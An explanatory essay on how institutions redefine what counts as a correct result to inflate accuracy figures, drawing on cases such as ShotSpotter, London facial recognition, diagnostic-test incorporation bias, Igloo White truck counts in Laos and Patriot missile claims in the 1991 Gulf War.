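# How institutions redefine what counts as a correct result so that their systems look accurate

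## How the definition of a correct result changes an accuracy score

Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that police on London's railways spent £320,000 on live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. The police scanned more than 500,000 faces, got one false match and made no arrests directly from the scans. The official British false alert rate divides false alerts by the number of people who walk past the camera, so the system's rate was about 0.0002%.

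An accuracy score is the share of a system's results that were correct. Calculating it requires a record of what the system did and a rule for deciding which results were correct. The institution that owns the system often writes the rule, so it can raise the score by changing the rule without changing the system. This happens in armies, police forces, hospitals and software companies, and the temptation grows with the stakes, a pattern known as Campbell's law. Some of the systems are machines that classify things, such as sensors, cameras and AI models. Others are ways of managing people, with scores such as a police force's count of serious thefts or a hospital's share of patients seen on time. These scores also depend on a rule, because someone decides which thefts are serious and when a wait begins.

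### Precision, recall and the reference standard

A positive case is an instance of the thing a system exists to find or bring about: a gunshot, say, or a resolved customer complaint. When the system flags something that really is a positive case, the result is a true positive. When it flags something that isn't, the result is a false positive, and a real case that it fails to flag is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

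- precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)
- recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of alerts that were right, and recall is the share of real cases that the system found. Raising one tends to lower the other. A detector that flags every loud noise will miss few gunshots, but most of its alerts will be false.

Medical researchers use "sensitivity" for recall and "positive predictive value" for precision. They also use specificity, the share of people without a disease who test negative. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, decline to use "accuracy" for the overall share of correct answers, because a test that always comes back negative is 99.9% accurate by that measure for a disease that one person in 1,000 has.

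Calculating any of these ratios requires a reference standard, the procedure that decides what each case really was. *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Worster and Carpenter, 2008) lists several used in medicine, including an MRI scan, an autopsy, the patient's recovery and an expert's opinion, and notes that sometimes no acceptable standard exists. Outside medicine, the standard is often weaker. It may depend on a patrol officer finding shell casings in the dark or a customer writing back, and either will leave many cases undecided.

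### A hundred alerts

An institution can get a higher accuracy score from the same results in four ways. It can choose how to count unverified cases, widen the definition of a positive case, narrow that definition, or choose the denominator.

Suppose a system issues 100 alerts in a month. Investigators check 30 and find that 12 are genuine and 18 are false. Nobody checks the other 70. Members of the public complain about 5 of the false alerts. The system's precision then depends on the rule for unverified cases, which decides whether a case that nobody could check or did check counts as a success, counts as a failure or is left out.

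| Rule | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified alerts count as failures | 12 ÷ 100 | 12% |
| Unverified alerts drop out | 12 ÷ 30 | 40% |
| Unverified alerts count as successes | (12 + 70) ÷ 100 | 82% |
| Only errors that drew a complaint count as errors | (100 − 5) ÷ 100 | 95% |

Some of these figures are better estimates than others. If the investigators judged their 30 cases correctly, the true precision is between 12% and 82%, so 95% is impossible. That figure comes only from counting as correct 13 alerts that investigators had already found false. The 40% figure is a sound estimate if the 30 alerts were a fair sample of the 100, but it is too high if investigators chose the ones that looked most promising. Checking even 20 of the remaining 70, picked at random, would do more to establish the true precision than arguing about the rule.

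ShotSpotter, a system sold by SoundThinking, uses microphones around a city to detect gunfire and alert the police. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* gives the outcome of 940 alerts in June 2023. Officers confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm 771. Precision is 13% if the unconfirmed alerts count as failures, 72% if they are excluded and 95% if they count as successes. The police department objected to the 13% figure, arguing that officers record only what they find at the scene and that evidence may turn up later. The objection is fair, but the department kept no data on later confirmations, so nobody can say how far 13% is from the true figure. The 72% figure also has a weakness, because shell casings can confirm a shooting but very little can prove that one didn't happen.

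SoundThinking's claim of 97% accuracy for ShotSpotter relies on a version of the complaint rule. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which the company commissioned, put accuracy for 2022 at 97.63% and false alerts at 0.36%. An error lowered the accuracy score only if a client reported it and SoundThinking, on review, agreed. To test whether clients who seldom report errors were inflating the score, Edgeworth recalculated it as if the clients that reported the fewest errors had reported as many as the client at the tenth percentile. It treated all the extra reports as real errors, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. But the client at the tenth percentile also reports few errors, so the test would not show whether police departments in general fail to report alerts that lead to an empty street.

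Researchers have no agreed way to score a firearms examiner's inconclusive answers. An examiner who compares two cartridge cases may answer "identification" (the same gun fired both), "elimination" (different guns did) or "inconclusive". Some calculations treat every inconclusive answer as correct because it truthfully reflects the examiner's uncertainty, while others treat it as an error because the examiner failed to decide, as *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* explains. In Ames II, a major study of examiners' performance, well over 40% of comparisons ended as inconclusive, according to *A call for open science in forensics*. Suppose 100 comparisons produced one wrong answer and 40 inconclusive ones (invented numbers). The error rate would be 1% if inconclusive answers counted as correct, 1.7% if they were excluded and 41% if they counted as errors. *The Neglected Error*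 (2024) points out that calling a comparison inconclusive, when the examiner might have called it an elimination, can arbitrarily lower the false negative rate.

No way of handling unverified cases is neutral. Leaving them out is the most likely to mislead if the easy cases are also the ones that get checked, even though it looks like the modest choice.

### Widening and narrowing the category

Suppose the 40% estimate is right, so 40 of the 100 alerts were genuine, and hospital and court records show 100 real events in the same month. The system found 40 of those events, so its recall is 40%. The institution then announces that 50 of the 60 missed events were too minor to count. That leaves 50 events, of which the system found 40, so its recall rises to 80%.

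Narrowing a category can be reasonable, since a system built to find serious events shouldn't be penalized for missing trivial ones. It becomes suspect when an institution applies the threshold only to the events the system missed. Suppose half of the 40 events the system found were as minor as the excluded misses. Applying the threshold to them too would leave 20 serious events found and 10 missed, for a recall of 67%. Precision would drop from 40% to 20%, because half of the alerts previously counted as correct would become false alarms.

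Widening the target category can raise precision. If investigators found 18 of 30 alerts false, and 9 of those 18 were fireworks, then redefining the target from "gunshot" to "explosive noise" makes 21 of the 30 alerts genuine and raises precision from 40% to 70%. Recall should fall, because every firework the system ignored now counts as a miss, but an institution that publishes only precision doesn't have to report this.

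### The denominator

The remaining method is to keep the same error count but divide it by a different total. If the 100 alerts came from a million recorded sounds, the 18 known false alerts are 60% of the 30 alerts that anyone checked, but 0.0018% of the sounds.

British police measure facial recognition errors as a share of the people scanned rather than of the alerts raised. The College of Policing's *Terminology* defines the false alert rate as false alerts divided by the number of people who pass through the camera's zone. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology, gives an example from Oxford Circus in February 2020, where cameras scanned 8,600 faces and raised seven false alerts and one genuine one. The false alerts made up 0.08% of the faces scanned and 88% of the alerts.

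Both figures are true, but a commuter who worries about a wrongful stop should look at the share of faces, while an officer about to stop someone needs the share of alerts. The share of faces cannot distinguish a useful system from a useless one, because a camera that never raised an alert would have a perfect score. In Croydon, in south London, more than 470,000 people walked past police cameras between October 2025 and March 2026, with one false alert and 173 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. The false alert rate there was about 0.0002%, practically the same as in the railway trial that led to no direct arrests. The railway cameras had scanned some 330,000 faces by June 2026. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports no correct alerts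 up to then, so precision was 0%, based on a single alert.

### Incorporation bias

The people who check a system's results often don't do so independently of the system. If its own output is part of the evidence for judging whether it was right, the resulting error is called incorporation bias. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a test may look better than it is unless researchers interpret it and establish the true diagnosis separately. They were trying to explain why so many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after promising early results.

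If a patient has the disease by definition whenever the test is positive, a positive result cannot be wrong. Usually the circularity is only partial and harder to notice. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of a blood test for acute heart failure in which two cardiologists decided from the patients' charts who had had the condition. The cardiologists did not see the blood test results, so that part of the study was sound. But they did see the chest X-rays, and the study reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues observe that this shows only that the cardiologists gave heart size a lot of weight.

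Incorporation bias normally raises both sensitivity and specificity, and knowing this makes even a flawed study usable. Worster and Carpenter discuss research on how well X-rays and CT scans reveal blocked shunts in children. Shunts are tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The researchers used the neurosurgeon's decision to operate as the reference standard, although the surgeons had undoubtedly looked at the scans. The scans still proved to be rather poor tests, and since the bias could only have made them look better, that conclusion stands. Worster and Carpenter argue that incorporation bias matters most when the results are excellent. This concern applies to an institution that reports 97% on a standard that includes its own output.

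New York's contract for ShotSpotter set a target of 90%, but the formula for measuring it was flawed. According to the New York City Comptroller, the formula divided the number of published alerts by that number plus the number of shootings the company had missed or wrongly dismissed. This resembles recall, but it counts every alert as a true positive, whether or not a shooting took place. In Manhattan in January 2022, there were 102 alerts, 18 missed shootings and 2 wrongly dismissed ones, which gives 84%. A hundred more false alarms would have raised the result to 91% and met the target.

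Police in the United States use a roadside sobriety test as part of a procedure for recognising drivers on drugs. Three studies are supposed to validate that procedure, but all three used the sobriety test both as the test under examination and as the standard for who was impaired, according to *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*. A similar overlap can occur in medical AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review from October 2026, warns about models that take a molecular test as an input when the same test helps to define which nodules are benign.

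A related problem, partial verification bias, occurs when a positive result makes a case more likely to be checked and only checked cases enter the calculation. As an extreme example, Kohn and colleagues cite a study of 1,366 children in which pain in the lower right abdomen was 96% sensitive for appendicitis and only 5% specific, which would make it worthless as a sign. But every child in the study had already had an appendix removed. Most children without the pain never had surgery, so the study left out many who had neither the pain nor appendicitis, which made specificity too low, and any who had appendicitis without the pain and were not operated on, which made sensitivity too high.

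If an institution investigates only its own alerts, its system's measured recall will be 100%, because its files contain no events that the system missed. In the example of the 100 alerts, the files would contain 12 confirmed events, all of which the system flagged.

Medicine has a checklist for these errors, called QUADAS, which reviewers apply to studies of diagnostic tests. With the original version, reviewers checked whether the reference standard was independent of the test and whether the whole sample, or a random part of it, had been verified, according to *How does study quality affect the results of a diagnostic meta-analysis?* A third version, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026, according to the University of Bristol. Police contracts and company dashboards have no equivalent that reviewers routinely apply.

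### Better systems, false records and honest revisions

A score can also rise because the system improves or because someone falsifies a record, and people easily confuse both with a change of definition. If engineers retune the detector and next month 20 of 30 investigated alerts prove genuine under the old rule, precision has risen from 40% to 67% because the detector works better. If an officer finds spent fireworks and writes "gunshot confirmed", the score rises because the record is false.

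Changing the definition of a correct result can move the published figure from 12% to 82% even when every entry in the file is true, including the 70 that read "not checked". This is easier to undo than falsification, because anyone who has the files and the old rule can recalculate the old score. If an officer falsified the entries, recalculation can't recover what the officer found. The distinction is less clear where the rule leaves room for judgment. A clerk who must decide whether a stolen bicycle was worth more than some threshold can choose a low estimate, and whether that is a generous reading of the rule or a false record depends on what the clerk believed.

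Definitions also change for good reasons. *Position* (2026) argues that every set of labels that machine-learning researchers treat as ground truth could have been constructed differently and given very different results. If so, the first definition has no special claim to be right, and raising the score does not by itself make a revision suspicious.

Researchers who test search engines cannot read every document in a large collection, so by convention they count any document that nobody has judged as irrelevant. This is the harshest of the rules for unverified cases, and it has a known weakness. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a test collection of this kind, sought to remove topics likely to contain many relevant documents that nobody had identified. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) used AI agents that debate whether a passage is relevant to recheck existing benchmarks. Among the top ten results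 from each of 25 search systems, an average of 17.1% were relevant passages that the benchmarks had left unlabelled. Some of the newer and more advanced systems returned more of these passages than conventional ones did, so the old labels had understated the better systems' scores in particular. Labelling the missing passages raises scores and makes them more accurate.

Even a well-founded revision needs to be read carefully. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people labelling medical images without AI help scored 60.4% against a dataset's original labels, and the same people's answers scored 78.4% against an independent standard set by radiologists. But the new standard kept only 27 of the 50 images, 21 of one class and 6 of the other, so a person who gave the more common answer every time would have scored 77.8%. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity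 and specificity, does not reward that strategy, and it rose from 60.4% to 76.4%, so most of the gain remains. AI assistance had also looked strongly beneficial under the original labels, but that conclusion changed materially under the radiologists' standard. The paper reports the results under both standards side by side, which is one feature that distinguishes an honest revision from a self-serving one.

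## Military systems that scored their own hits, 1967 to 1992

An air force can seldom inspect what it has bombed behind enemy lines, so it needs a rule for deciding from a distance what it destroyed. American aircrews applied such a rule to their own strikes over the jungle of southern Laos between 1968 and 1972. In 1991 the wreckage of Iraqi missiles fell on Israel and Saudi Arabia, where people could inspect it, but the US Army searched only some of the Saudi sites and relied heavily on signals from its own missile batteries.

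### Igloo White

In 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, concluded that the bombing of North Vietnam had failed. A group of scientists he consulted, the Jason Summer Study, recommended placing electronic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North's network of supply routes through southern Laos, and bombing the traffic they detected. Aircraft dropped the sensors, which picked up either vibrations or sounds. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a base at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where IBM computers calculated each convoy's position and speed. The system, called Igloo White, had an operational test in late 1967.

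Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay on the history of automated targeting, puts the number of sensors at 20,000. That is probably a cumulative total, since aircraft had to keep replacing sensors as their batteries ran down. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), the Air Force's history of the campaign, gives a little over 800 in place during the 1970–71 dry season.

Seventh Air Force, the command that ran the air war, used the system in seven campaigns called Commando Hunt. The odd-numbered campaigns took place in the dry season, when most of the trucks moved. In the most automated kind of attack, an intelligence officer at a console watched a string of sensors respond to a convoy, and a computer predicted when the trucks would pass a chosen point on the road. A controller radioed the time and place to jets, which timed their bombs to land at that moment. The jets attacked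 at night and often through cloud.

The results of these strikes on trucks were hard to see. Between July 1970 and March 1971, weather completely hid the results of nearly 40% of them, according to CHECO (2020), a once-secret Air Force report on the war in Laos that is now online. Crews reported 338 trucks destroyed in 2,586 strikes on moving traffic. Air Force analysts thought that figure was conservative, but they had no other estimate. General Alton Slay, who ran operations at Seventh Air Force in 1972, doubted that anyone could prove these attacks had destroyed a single truck.

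In the dry season of 1970–71, AC-130 gunships, large aircraft with cannon and their own night-vision equipment, accounted for 12,741 of the roughly 20,900 trucks that crews reported destroyed or damaged. The total therefore depended mostly on how the gunship crews counted.

### How a truck came to count as destroyed

During Commando Hunt V, from October 1970 to April 1971, a gunship crew that hit a truck with a 40-millimetre shell reported the truck destroyed, even if it did not explode or catch fire. If the shell landed just short, the crew reported the truck damaged. No higher headquarters had ordered this rule, and CHECO calls its appearance in late 1970 inexplicable. The rule did have some basis, because the gunships had a new shell with a metal lining that burned on impact, and the Air Force estimated that a direct hit would destroy a truck. Experience also seemed to show that fragments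 did considerable damage from 10 to 30 feet away.

Under this rule, crews of all aircraft reported 16,226 trucks destroyed and 4,700 damaged, up from 6,428 and 3,604 in the previous dry season. Over the same period, the number of fires and secondary explosions they reported when attacking trucks fell from about 22,000 to 16,000. Destroying two and a half times as many trucks ought to start more fires, but the two numbers can easily move in opposite directions if crews can claim a truck without a fire.

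Near the end of the campaign, the Air Force tested the rule. Gunships fired at standard American trucks at Bien Hoa, in South Vietnam, while observers recorded the damage. Near misses did little beyond flattening tyres. Direct hits that caused no fire or explosion did not destroy the trucks, and some did only minor, easily repaired damage. Seventh Air Force then told crews to count a truck as destroyed only if it exploded or burned. It did not revise the campaign's reported total, but it published an estimate of the total under the new rule.

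| Commando Hunt V | Destroyed | Damaged | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunships, old rule | 10,112 | 2,629 | 12,741 |
| Gunships, new rule | 4,595 | 6,137 | 10,732 |
| All aircraft, old rule for gunships | 16,226 | 4,700 | 20,926 |
| All aircraft, new rule for gunships | about 11,000 | about 8,000 | about 19,000 |

The new rule cut the gunships' count of destroyed trucks by more than half. The combined total of trucks destroyed or damaged by all aircraft fell by only about a tenth, because most of the trucks no longer counted as destroyed were counted as damaged instead. The campaign's best-known statistic, the 46,000 trucks that Seventh Air Force claimed over four dry seasons, also combines the two categories, according to Nalty, so a truck that needed a small repair counts as much as one that was destroyed.

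At Bien Hoa, a sustained fire did not guarantee that a truck was beyond saving, and the North Vietnamese could strip a wreck for parts. As CHECO points out, a crew's report of a destroyed truck meant that the truck had met the criteria, not that North Vietnam had one truck fewer. Crews could therefore follow the rule honestly and still report far more losses than the enemy suffered.

### Photographs, inventories and the missing wrecks

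The Air Force had already tried to check the claims with photographs. In the dry season of 1969–70, strike crews sent the coordinates of their claimed kills to a reconnaissance wing, which photographed the sites. The requests covered 4,747 claimed kills. The wing got good pictures of most of the sites but confirmed only 171 kills, or 3.6%. Its commander said that some coordinates were wrong, that the North Vietnamese dragged some wrecks under the trees, and that foliage hid others, but he still thought the wing should have confirmed many more.

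For the reasons he gave, the true share was higher than 3.6%, perhaps much higher. But the official count treated every unconfirmed kill as a success. Air Force personnel joked that the "Great Laotian Truck Eater" had taken the missing wrecks, according to Artificial Bureaucracy. Later, photo interpreters using videotape from the gunships could verify up to half of the reported hits, though fires and explosions blinded the cameras and a hit did not necessarily mean a kill.

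Comparing the claims with the number of trucks available to destroy was a more telling check. Sensors near the border counted trucks entering and leaving Laos. The difference, about 4,500 for Commando Hunt V, is a rough measure of how many stayed behind, including those that bombs destroyed. Analysts added 1,500 for trucks that the sensors had missed or that had already been in Laos. The total of 6,000 was less than a third of the 20,926 that crews had claimed.

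The claims for that one season also exceeded North Vietnam's estimated truck inventory, yet reconnaissance aircraft still photographed thousands of trucks there while other trucks kept driving through Laos. Artificial Bureaucracy credits this comparison to the CIA. CHECO makes it without mentioning the agency, and its endnotes list a US Air Force message of February 1971 on the North's truck inventory. So the Air Force could see the contradiction while the campaign was still going on. General William Momyer, a former commander of Seventh Air Force, later said that claims had at times been double the inventory.

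Intelligence analysts at Nakhon Phanom estimated that the transport network in southern Laos had about 3,375 trucks at any given time, which means that the crews claimed to have hit the whole fleet six times over in seven months. North Vietnam asked its allies for a record 5,000 to 6,000 trucks for the following year, which suggests that losses were heavy, but this was far too few to replace 16,000 trucks. The request may not have reflected losses at all, since Nalty notes that the North could have been stocking up for its 1972 offensive.

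In May 1970 the headquarters of Pacific Air Forces pointed out that at most 2,100 more trucks had entered Laos than had left it that season, while crews had claimed almost 10,000. Seventh Air Force answered that the sensors missed much of the traffic because the North Vietnamese kept building roads. That was true, but sensors that missed so many trucks entering Laos would also miss trucks leaving it, which undermined the Air Force's claim, based on sensors at the exits, that few supplies were getting through.

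It estimated that during Commando Hunt V about 60,500 tons of supplies entered Laos and 7,070 tons, or 12%, came out. Analysts got the second figure by counting the trucks that sensors detected near the exits and subtracting those that aircrews reported destroyed between there and the border. This is incorporation bias, because the crews' claims lowered the estimate that seemed to confirm their success.

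Estimates of the supplies destroyed also depended on conventions. In the first campaign, a destroyed truck counted as 2.09 tons of lost cargo and a damaged one as 0.52 tons. In the third, analysts counted 750 pounds of supplies for every fire or secondary explosion at a depot until 24 March 1970. After that they counted 1,000 pounds, because new intelligence suggested that the depots held more than they had thought. The change raised the estimate by a third for the same number of fires and explosions.

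The campaign probably did become more destructive, but the evidence does not support the claimed number of destroyed trucks. The difference between the number of trucks entering Laos and the smaller number leaving roughly doubled between the 1969–70 and 1970–71 dry seasons. The number counted as destroyed rose by about two-thirds even under the stricter rule. According to CHECO, nobody disputed the improvement on earlier years.

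Some senior officers thought the truck count measured the wrong thing. General David Jones, who had served at Seventh Air Force headquarters, argued that the campaign could have succeeded completely without destroying a single truck, because its purpose was to keep supplies out of South Vietnam. The CIA dismissed the statistics as a "numbers game" and held that the only valid test was how much fighting the enemy could sustain in the South. The campaign did poorly on that test. At the end of March 1972 North Vietnam invaded with tanks, artillery and large stocks of supplies. General Lucius Clay, who commanded Pacific Air Forces, asked how the sensors had missed so much of this material. C. V. Sturdevant, an analyst on his staff, replied that the estimates had been wrong and that much of it had probably come by roads the Americans didn't know about. Nalty concludes that the campaign did no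 more than inconvenience the enemy.

### Counting the dead

In South Vietnam, the body count was a standard measure of progress. Friendly patrols could not count corpses on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, so Seventh Air Force used a formula. During the first Commando Hunt campaign, analysts assumed that air strikes killed 5% of the soldiers passing through southern Laos, which gave 4,295 deaths among an estimated 85,900 men. For the people who worked on the trail, they estimated how many it took to drive a truck or man a gun and how many of them a given type of bomb would kill, then multiplied by the number of bombs. The total came to 20,723 dead. A bomb that fell into unbroken forest could add to this total, whereas the truck count required a crew to see a shell land. Nalty calls the method "an exercise in metaphysics rather than mathematics". The Air Force later let it lapse but kept counting trucks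 and tonnage. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968, admitted that such statistics were an imperfect gauge of progress but observed that many of the goals set by civilian leaders were themselves statistical.

### The Patriot missile in 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The US Army tried to shoot them down with Patriot, an anti-aircraft missile it had adapted for use against short-range ballistic missiles. No army had used a missile defence in combat before. Television showed bright explosions in the night sky, and officials reported an almost perfect record.

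*Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), written by a panel of physicists set up by the American Physical Society, is the fullest account of the dispute. The panel reports that about 80 Scuds flew well enough to land in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia. Patriot batteries "engaged" about 44 of them, roughly 16 over Israel and 28 over Saudi Arabia. The Pentagon counted a Scud as engaged if a battery launched at least one Patriot at it, whatever happened afterwards.

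Counting by engagement left out the Scuds that no battery fired at, and a battery that launched several Patriots at one Scud needed only one of them to work. The Army fired 158 Patriots in all. Its final claim of success in 59% of engagements amounts to about 26 Scuds. That would be 33% of the 80 Scuds, although some of the rest may have come down outside the area the batteries could defend. Counting by engagement is still sensible, because people in a town under attack care whether the warhead arrives, not how many interceptors missed it first.

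### How an engagement became a kill

A Patriot missile flew up the path that the Scud was coming down. Its warhead held 45 kilograms of metal pellets, and a small radar fuse in the missile's nose set off the explosive when it sensed a target nearby. The pellets were likely to destroy a Scud's warhead only if the explosion was within about 5 to 10 metres of it.

The first record of a kill came from the battery's computer. The missile sent signals to the ground until it exploded. If the signals stopped at the expected moment, a symbol appeared on the operator's screen and the system recorded a probable kill. If the missile never found a target, it self-destructed after a short delay and the system recorded a miss. The computer therefore had data on whether the fuse had worked on time, but none on whether any pellets had hit the Scud.

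Patriot's chief engineer told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that the fuse could sense a target and detonate the warhead at up to six times the required distance. At that distance, the warhead's pellets spread over about 36 times the area, and the chance of a kill is extremely low. "However, the system would still record a kill," the engineer said.

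A Patriot might also go after the wrong object. Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to make them fly further, and they tended to break up as they fell, so the warhead came down with a trail of debris. At least 45% of the Patriots went after debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992). An explosion next to a fuel tank could look like a kill on the screen. Television footage of explosions was no better as evidence, because a Patriot exploded in the sky whether it succeeded or failed.

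Israeli officers noticed the problem early. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, testified that on the first day of operations Patriot batteries reported hits on Scuds that then exploded on the ground. A reported hit meant only that a Patriot warhead had exploded where and when its operators intended.

Better records might have settled how many Scud warheads Patriot missiles destroyed, but crews did not routinely run data recorders, apparently for fear of causing a malfunction. They could print some tracking data by pressing a button, but seldom did. An Army office collected reports from the field by telephone and entered them in a spreadsheet. GAO found several cases in which operators had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. In other cases, the telephone notes described a Scud as diverted from a protected area, but the spreadsheet listed its warhead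 as destroyed. The manager responsible was not surprised, because he had built the spreadsheet to keep up with events, not to analyze performance. The Army still used it as one of two main sources for its first assessment.

### When nobody found a crater

The other main source was a study of damage on the ground. It assumed that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead in the air unless someone found damage from the warhead below. That inference is fair if people search carefully, but some units in Saudi Arabia did not search, and the study covered only about a third of the engagements there. It depended on one engineer, who spent 5 days in the country in February 1991 and 19 days in March. The engineer reached sites days or weeks after impact, when workers had often already filled in the crater and removed the debris.

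This rule counted unverified cases as successes, so the less anyone searched, the higher the score. The Congressional Research Service found engagements where the Army cited the study as showing no damage, although other people had seen damage. In one, American and Saudi officials had found pieces of a Scud and a Patriot in a crater.

Charles Zraket, a former president of the MITRE Corporation, defended this kind of evidence at the hearing. A Scud carried 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to flatten most houses, and more than 30 Scuds had fallen in each of the inhabited areas. Zraket argued that if the warheads had exploded, the devastation would have been obvious. His argument is stronger for Tel Aviv, where the Israelis searched quickly and systematically, than for the many claimed kills that fell in desert, sea or thinly populated country. It also doesn't explain why a warhead failed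 to explode. Some Scuds that no Patriot had attacked broke up in flight and landed as duds or burned only partly. When a Patriot had been nearby, the Army treated the same behaviour as evidence of a kill. Without knowing how often Iraqi warheads failed by themselves, nobody could say how many duds to credit to Patriot.

### From 96% to 9%

Wartime statements put the success rate at 100%. The Army reported 96% in March 1991, 69% in May, and 59% in April 1992. The last figure followed a second study, which dropped the spreadsheet, added more information on ground damage, and sorted its results by how much confidence the scorers had in them.

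| Basis for the count | Share of engagements | Approximate number of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Army, March 1991 | 96% | 42 |
| Army, May 1991 | 69% | 30 |
| Army, April 1992 | 59% | 26 |
| Warhead kills in which the Army had high confidence | 25% | 11 |
| High-confidence kills with strong evidence, according to GAO | 9% | 4 |

The 59% covered more than destroyed warheads. The Army told the hearing that Patriot had hit, though not necessarily destroyed, 40% of the Scuds it engaged over Israel and 70% of those over Saudi Arabia. Its scorers also credited Patriot with "mission kills" when they believed it had knocked a Scud off course or weakened the explosion. The physicists' panel doubted that Patriot had knocked Scuds off course, since a few 50-gram pellets could hardly push a falling warhead aside. The pellets might have changed the way it moved through the air, but a broken-up Scud already fell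 so erratically that no one could predict precisely where it would have landed.

The House Committee on Government Operations gives the Army's figure for Scuds destroyed as 52%. This may be lower than the 59% figure because it leaves out some of these partial successes.

GAO considered evidence strong if, for example, a recovered warhead had Patriot fragments or holes in it, or radar data showed Scud debris in the air just after the Patriot exploded. Only about 4 of the 11 high-confidence cases had such evidence. In some of the other 7, the data proved only that a Patriot had come close to a Scud. The committee had serious doubts even about the 4. It accepted that the true number might be higher but found the evidence for any other kills even weaker. The Congressional Research Service thought the Army's own method supported perhaps one destroyed warhead. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister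 during the war, later said Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

The committee attributed the false claims of success to the confusion of war, misleading signals from the computer and the lack of systematic searches. It did not accuse the Army of inventing results, and it thought President Bush and General Norman Schwarzkopf probably hadn't known their claims were false. It was less satisfied with the later assessments, which nine officials from the Patriot programme and related offices had worked on with staff from Raytheon, the company that made the missile. By April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for its analysis. General Jay Garner told the hearing that the Army had collected the best data it could in a war and knew Patriot had been an operational success, even without scientific proof.

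### The television tapes

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, first challenged the official rate using Israeli press reports of casualties and damaged buildings, figures that neither the Army nor Raytheon had produced. Damage was greater after Patriot arrived than before. The difference was not statistically significant, but Postol argued that it was incompatible with a success rate of 96%. Robert Stein, an engineer at Raytheon, published a rebuttal, but a later, more detailed study by three physicists supported Postol.

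Postol and a colleague, George Lewis, then studied videotapes that television crews had shot of the attacks. A video camera takes 30 frames a second, and at an altitude of 10 to 12 kilometres a Scud moves about 70 metres between frames. The fireball from an exploding Patriot stays almost still for 10 to 15 frames, so they used it as a fixed marker. In the first frame that showed the fireball, they measured the distance from its centre to the Scud, then divided it by the distance the Scud moved per frame.

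If the result was three or more, they called the attempt a clear miss. The Patriot had exploded at some unknown moment since the previous frame, and the Scud could have moved by up to one frame's travel in that time. Subtracting this leaves a true miss of at least two frames' travel:

- smallest possible miss = (gap in frames − 1) × distance travelled per frame
- for a gap of three frames at high altitude: (3 − 1) × 70 metres = 140 metres

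The pellets were effective to about 10 metres. The threshold of three did not matter, because no attempt fell between it and the cases in which the fireball covered the Scud. In those cases Lewis and Postol did not estimate the distance. They followed the object that came out of the fireball and looked for a flash when it hit the ground, or for reports of heavy damage there.

The best tapes showed up to 32 attempts to intercept up to 17 Scuds. In 24 attempts the Patriot clearly missed, and in 8 the fireball covered the Scud. Adding less complete tapes of another 12 Scuds, Lewis and Postol scored 29 engagements, about two-thirds of the total. They found 28 failures, one case they could not decide and no destroyed warheads. A few engagements may appear twice, but there were at least 26 separate failures. Even if Patriot had succeeded in every engagement that was not filmed, its success rate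 could not have exceeded about 41%.

### Could the tapes have shown a success?

The Army and Raytheon argued that commercial video could not show whether a Patriot had worked. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who used charts and tapes prepared by Raytheon, made this argument at the House hearing. He said that the Scud has already flown on by the time a camera records the explosion, so even a perfect interception will show the Patriot exploding behind its target. If he was right, the critics were judging Patriot by a test it could almost never pass.

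Sullivan and colleagues agree that a successful Patriot would appear to explode behind the Scud, but they argue that Lewis and Postol would not have mistaken this for a clear miss. The apparent gap would be less than the distance travelled in one frame, and Lewis and Postol counted a clear miss only when the gap was at least three frames' travel. The fireballs on the tapes also appeared 50 to 400 metres wide, so a Scud close enough for the pellets to destroy it would have been inside the fireball for several frames. Lewis and Postol would have classed that engagement as a possible kill.

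The critics' criteria were strict in another respect. In one engagement the Scud changed visibly after passing through the fireball, and searchers later recovered its warhead unexploded. The Army credited Patriot. Lewis and Postol scored a failure because pellets could hardly have reached the Scud's fuse, behind the warhead, without setting off the explosive. People in the target area might prefer the Army's definition, since an unexploded warhead does less damage. But even if the Army was right about this engagement, the result becomes one success in 29, or about 3%, far below the claimed 59%.

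Zimmerman's more serious objection was that the flashes on the ground might have come from the force of the impact, leftover fuel, or explosive that burned without detonating. A flash is the only evidence for nine of the 28 failures. A success rate of 59% is just possible if Patriot destroyed all nine of those warheads and also succeeded in practically every engagement that the tapes did not cover. Zimmerman also questioned whether the bright object on the tapes was the warhead. Lewis and Postol replied that it fell as fast as a warhead should, with little drag from the air, and that lighter debris would have fallen more slowly.

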